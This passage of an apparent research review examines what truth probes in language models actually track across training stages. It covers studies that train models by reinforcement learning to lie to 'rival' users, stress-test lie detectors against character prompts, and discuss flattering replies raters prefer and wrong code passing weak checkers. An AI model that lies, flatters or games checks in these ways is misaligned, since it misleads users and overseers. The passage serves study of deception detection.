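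The main weakness here is that nobody measured common opinion. A question qualified if some people would get it wrong, but if most would get it right, truth and common opinion still agree. A stricter test would survey people, or count how often a model's training text gives each answer, and keep only the questions on which the majority is wrong.

### Five things a feature might track

Common opinion is only one of the things a probe might detect instead of truth. Each stage of training could lead a model to represent something that usually accompanies truth, and each of these alternatives would produce a different pattern of results across the stages.

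| What the feature tracks | Expected pattern across training | Case that would separate it from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Forms in pretraining, and survives changes in what the model is rewarded for saying | (Should score obscure truths above popular falsehoods) |
| What people commonly write | Forms in pretraining, and changes mainly when the model trains on new text | A widespread misconception |
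| What the model is about to say | Changes whenever training or a prompt changes the answer | A question the model gets wrong, or a prompt that calls for a false answer |
| What raters approve | Strengthens during preference tuning | A false reply that raters prefer because it flatters them or sounds sure |
| What a checker accepts | Strengthens during RLVR, mostly on math and code | A wrong program that passes a weak test, or a right answer in a format the checker rejects |

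A direction that works equally well before and after tuning fits the first two rows. It can also fit the third, because base and chat models give the same verdict on most simple statements. It is only partial evidence against the last two rows. The direction exists before any rater or checker has rewarded the model, but pretraining text includes reviews, marked exams and test results, so a base model could already represent something like approval or a passing grade. The flat error signal across OLMo 2's RLVR checkpoints is similarly weak evidence against the last row, because that training barely changed the model's accuracy.

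Lost calibration is also ambiguous, because tuning can change a model's token confidence without changing what the model represents. Suppose a group of answers scores 0.8 along a direction in the model's middle layers, and 80% of them are right. In the base model, the later layers turn that score into a token confidence of 0.8. If tuning changes only the later layers, so that they turn the same score into 0.98, ECE on these answers rises from 0 to 0.18, but the direction and the information along it stay the same. A single temperature can repair calibration in some tuned models, which is consistent with this explanation.

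Measuring the probe's ranking and the token probabilities on the same answers would help to distinguish a change in the feature from a change in how the model converts it into an answer. If the probe ranks the answers as well as before but the token probabilities get worse, tuning has probably changed the conversion. If both rank the answers less well, the feature itself may have degraded.

### Labels that agree during training

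A probe can learn only the distinctions that its training labels make. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt states whether a flag is set to 0 or 1, and a user asks the model for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by recognizing a letter. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on this game by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every test trial.

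On ally trials, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be detecting either one. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the called-for answer add up to 1. In the trained Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials at the last layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the 0.006 alone that the model had learned to hide the truth.

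The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials. The flag's value also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may only have recovered a stored copy. Even so, the value was recoverable from a model whose output rule had changed about as much as possible.

When labels fit more than one property, they don't determine which one a probe will pick up. In one training run, Llama 3.1 8B learned to lie to rivals, and the probe fitted on allies scored 0.056. In another run, the same base model learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the flag's value, and the probe scored 0.815.

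In the same study, Jayabahu gave 14 different system prompts to a Llama 3.1 8B chat model that had not been trained for the game, and fitted a new probe for each prompt. These probes' AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under a separate reference prompt and left unchanged, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe 0.986, although both were perfect on new ally trials. The model's weights were the same throughout, so when refitted probes differ between two checkpoints, some of the difference may come from the fitting and not from the training stage.

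Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a similar ambiguity in correctness probes. A model's judgment of an answer usually matches whether the answer is right, so Lu looked for cases where the two strongly disagree. Directions fitted to correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The same directions showed this pattern on MMLU and a two-option version of TruthfulQA without refitting. A probe that detects the model's judgment rather than correctness can therefore transfer well to new subjects, because the judgment also transfers.

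### Playing a character who is wrong

Role-play separates truth from what a model is about to say, because a model playing Darwin will assert things it denies as an ordinary assistant. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used 15 historical characters, ten of them real people and five general types. For each, the researchers wrote 120 false claims the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an ether, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

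The lightest methods they used to induce the characters were a system prompt and a set of biographical examples. They also fine-tuned models on 300 replies in character, or used Open Character Training, which combines DPO with further fine-tuning on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

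On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The researchers also presented each claim as something the model had said, challenged the claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked a separate question whose answer depended on it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
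|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. Its claims are different, and its probe score covers only falsehoods about historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover all 13 categories tested.

After fine-tuning in character, the model gave its identity in character 98% of the time, but the probe's score rose by only 0.05. If the probe tracked whatever the model was about to say, its score should have risen sharply. The small rise doesn't seem to be due to placing the claims in the user's turn, before the model had said anything, since the researchers report that moving them to the assistant's turn made no significant difference.

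After fine-tuning, the claims that the characters believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths that both eras accept. If fine-tuning added only 0.05, these claims scored about 0.38 before it, far above ordinary falsehoods. The probe may therefore respond partly to how plausible a claim sounds. The researchers also warn that it could track coherence or likelihood.

Open Character Training lowered the probe scores of modern truths that the characters' eras rejected, but only on a probe refitted to each trained model. The original model's probe didn't show the drop, and the truth direction had turned considerably, with an average cosine of 0.40. Jayabahu's result is a reason for caution here, although the models' behavior also changed, with the trained models denying modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often.

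These experiments can't separate truth from today's common opinion. Claims about the ether were once widely accepted, but modern writers mostly treat them as errors, so a probe for what people now write would give nearly the same scores as one for truth.

### Lie detectors and the assistant's default belief

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had the models produce the false answers themselves. They used 15 characters who contradict established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, with about 100 yes/no questions for each. Three chat models answered every question in character and as a helpful assistant, which gave 8,916 responses after filtering. The researchers define a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives as an assistant with no incentive to lie, and they count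 any answer that contradicts it as a lie.

A probe can succeed on the original responses by detecting the system prompt, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows an assistant prompt. So the researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt. For example, "You are a staunch flat-earther" then precedes both the statement that the Earth is round and the statement that it is flat.

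Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes a false answer the more likely continuation.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say it.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is right but disobeys, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys.

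The table shows AUROC for six of the ten probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B, identified by training data.

| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Such statements as assistant replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
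| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Five of the six probes almost always ranked wrong answers that followed instructions above right answers that didn't. A feature representing approval would produce the same ranking, since raters reward following instructions. However, Ying and colleagues' truth probes scored only near chance when the user had asked for falsehoods. All three models in the new study were chat models. Running the compliance test on their base models would show whether the association came from tuning or pretraining.

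The new probe's training data added questions on which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because the true answer to those questions was already the less likely and less compliant one. Its score of 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt is more impressive, because its training data included no such characters. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

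von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the assistant's usual answer was false. That makes sense for catching lies, but it means that truth and default belief agree throughout the data. Most of the answers, such as that the Moon landing was real, are also what most people would say. The new probe can tell truth from the character's statement, from likelihood and from obedience, but nobody has shown that it can tell truth from an error the assistant shares with the public.

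### Confidence signals that come apart

Different measures of a model's confidence in the same answer can also conflict. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked chat models short factual questions and recorded four signals before and after a follow-up message: stated confidence, token confidence, P(True) (the model's judgment of its own answer), and the output of a probe trained to predict whether first answers were right and then left unchanged.

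The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on 200 trivia questions. The first two columns give the average change when the user asks again and when the user suggests a wrong answer. The last two show calibration and ranking before and after the wrong suggestion, on the 195 questions where all the signals were available.

| Signal | Asked again | Wrong suggestion | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
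| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.497 → 0.375 | 0.564 → 0.729 |
| Token confidence | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.230 → 0.411 | 0.852 → 0.630 |
| Unchanged probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | 0.118 → 0.260 | 0.848 → 0.649 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.220 → 0.203 | 0.852 → 0.862 |

The same message made stated confidence look better calibrated, made token confidence and the probe look worse, and left P(True) about the same. The improvement in stated confidence is doubtful because the model was still about as underconfident as before. Its average stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10 while its accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44. A single message shouldn't have moved these signals in different directions if they all measured one underlying belief.

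Tran argues that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true. The probe's score rose by 0.32 on the 81 answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again, even when the probe had been trained on other questions. The score also rose when a model switched to the right answer and fell when it gave up a right one, but these changes are weaker evidence because a truth probe would show them too.

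A general rise in scores on the second turn could explain some of that increase, but not the fall in AUROC after a wrong suggestion. The result held up on new questions in Llama 3 8B, but the scores barely rose in Qwen2 7B and fell in Mistral 7B and Phi-4. Stated confidence also varied by model, dropping after every kind of follow-up only in Qwen2.5 7B. The disagreement between readouts does generalize, so a study that reports a change in "confidence" after some training stage has shown a change in only one readout.

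### Criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require truth to be the model's goal. They compare models to people, who evolved under selection for reproductive success but still track the truth in some domains.

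Accuracy means the representation is mostly right where the model should know the facts. Truth directions meet this standard on simple statements. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled claims, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, and common opinion is usually right about those too.

Coherence requires a probe's verdicts to be logically consistent and to be the same for sentences with the same meaning. The evidence is mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements generalized well to logical combinations, at least in more capable models. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements can also handle negation, but Haller and colleagues found that even refitted probes were less accurate on unfamiliar wording.

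Uniformity requires one way of reading the representation to work across subjects, and researchers disagree about whether any does. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models and found that common probing methods gave no reliable, transferable direction and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. They also found that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically and have a distinct signal for statements that are neither. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria and got more favorable results: high accuracy in large models, reliable effects from steering, moderate coherence, and directions that were consistent across subjects when the training data were diverse. The choice of training data may explain part of the disagreement.

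The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it generates text. The best evidence comes from *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025), which collected wrong answers that three chat models had given even though the models could recall facts that ruled them out. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet give her real birthplace when asked directly. When the models continued writing after these answers, they took back at most 26% of them. A probe trained on other trivia questions was better at predicting which answers a model would take back than at predicting which were right.

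Yang and Jia then pushed the activation at the end of each answer along a direction computed from the same trivia data. Pushing it towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones, while pushing it towards "right" almost stopped retractions. The models therefore seem to use something along this direction to assess the answer they have just given, and that assessment is often mistaken. Fine-tuning the models to retract their errors made the probe's scores more accurate, and the original direction still controlled retraction.

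A feature for common opinion could pass all four tests, including use, because common opinion would help a model predict human text. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that replacing false beliefs with true ones should generally improve a model's performance. A sharper test of use could apply this idea to tasks where acting on a popular misconception leads to failure.

The criteria also don't require a representation to stay the same during training, and Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to impose such a condition while a model's weights are changing. A truth direction that changes between the base and chat models could therefore be belief-like in both.

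### Information, selection and use

Even complete measurements might not settle what a feature represents, because philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content. On informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about. A model has contact with the world only through text, but *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) notes that people's links to Aristotle also run entirely through texts and testimony. On these theories, probe accuracy and transfer are directly relevant to what a state represents. But a truth direction carries information about both the facts and common opinion. One natural reply is that it represents whichever it carries more information about. Finding out which requires statements on which the two conflict.

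On other theories, what a state represents depends on what it was selected for. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models can meet this condition too, because learning to predict moves in the board game Othello, for example, leads a model to build an internal representation of the board. On this view, what a feature represents depends on what each training stage rewarded and whether the feature helped to earn the reward. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pretraining favors probable continuations even when they make no sense, whereas RLHF selects against inappropriate replies because they are inappropriate. If so, a tuned model could acquire the task of giving true answers even if its base model had only the task of predicting text.

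If a direction's content depends on what training selected it for, the same direction could represent one thing in the base model and another in the chat model. Raters' judgments are only a rough guide to truth. In the experiments by Leng and colleagues, a reward model usually preferred the version of a reply that sounded more confident, and a feature selected by that reward would serve to gain approval. But later training may have left the direction unchanged, in which case its content would still come from pretraining.

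For theories that emphasize use, the relevant data are interventions such as Yang and Jia's, which show what a model does with a feature now. Interventions could also provide evidence about selection. Researchers could remove the direction from each checkpoint and measure how much the next-token penalty rises, or the reward falls, on claims where popular opinion is wrong. If removing the direction at some stage doesn't raise the penalty or lower the reward, training at that stage probably didn't favor keeping it.
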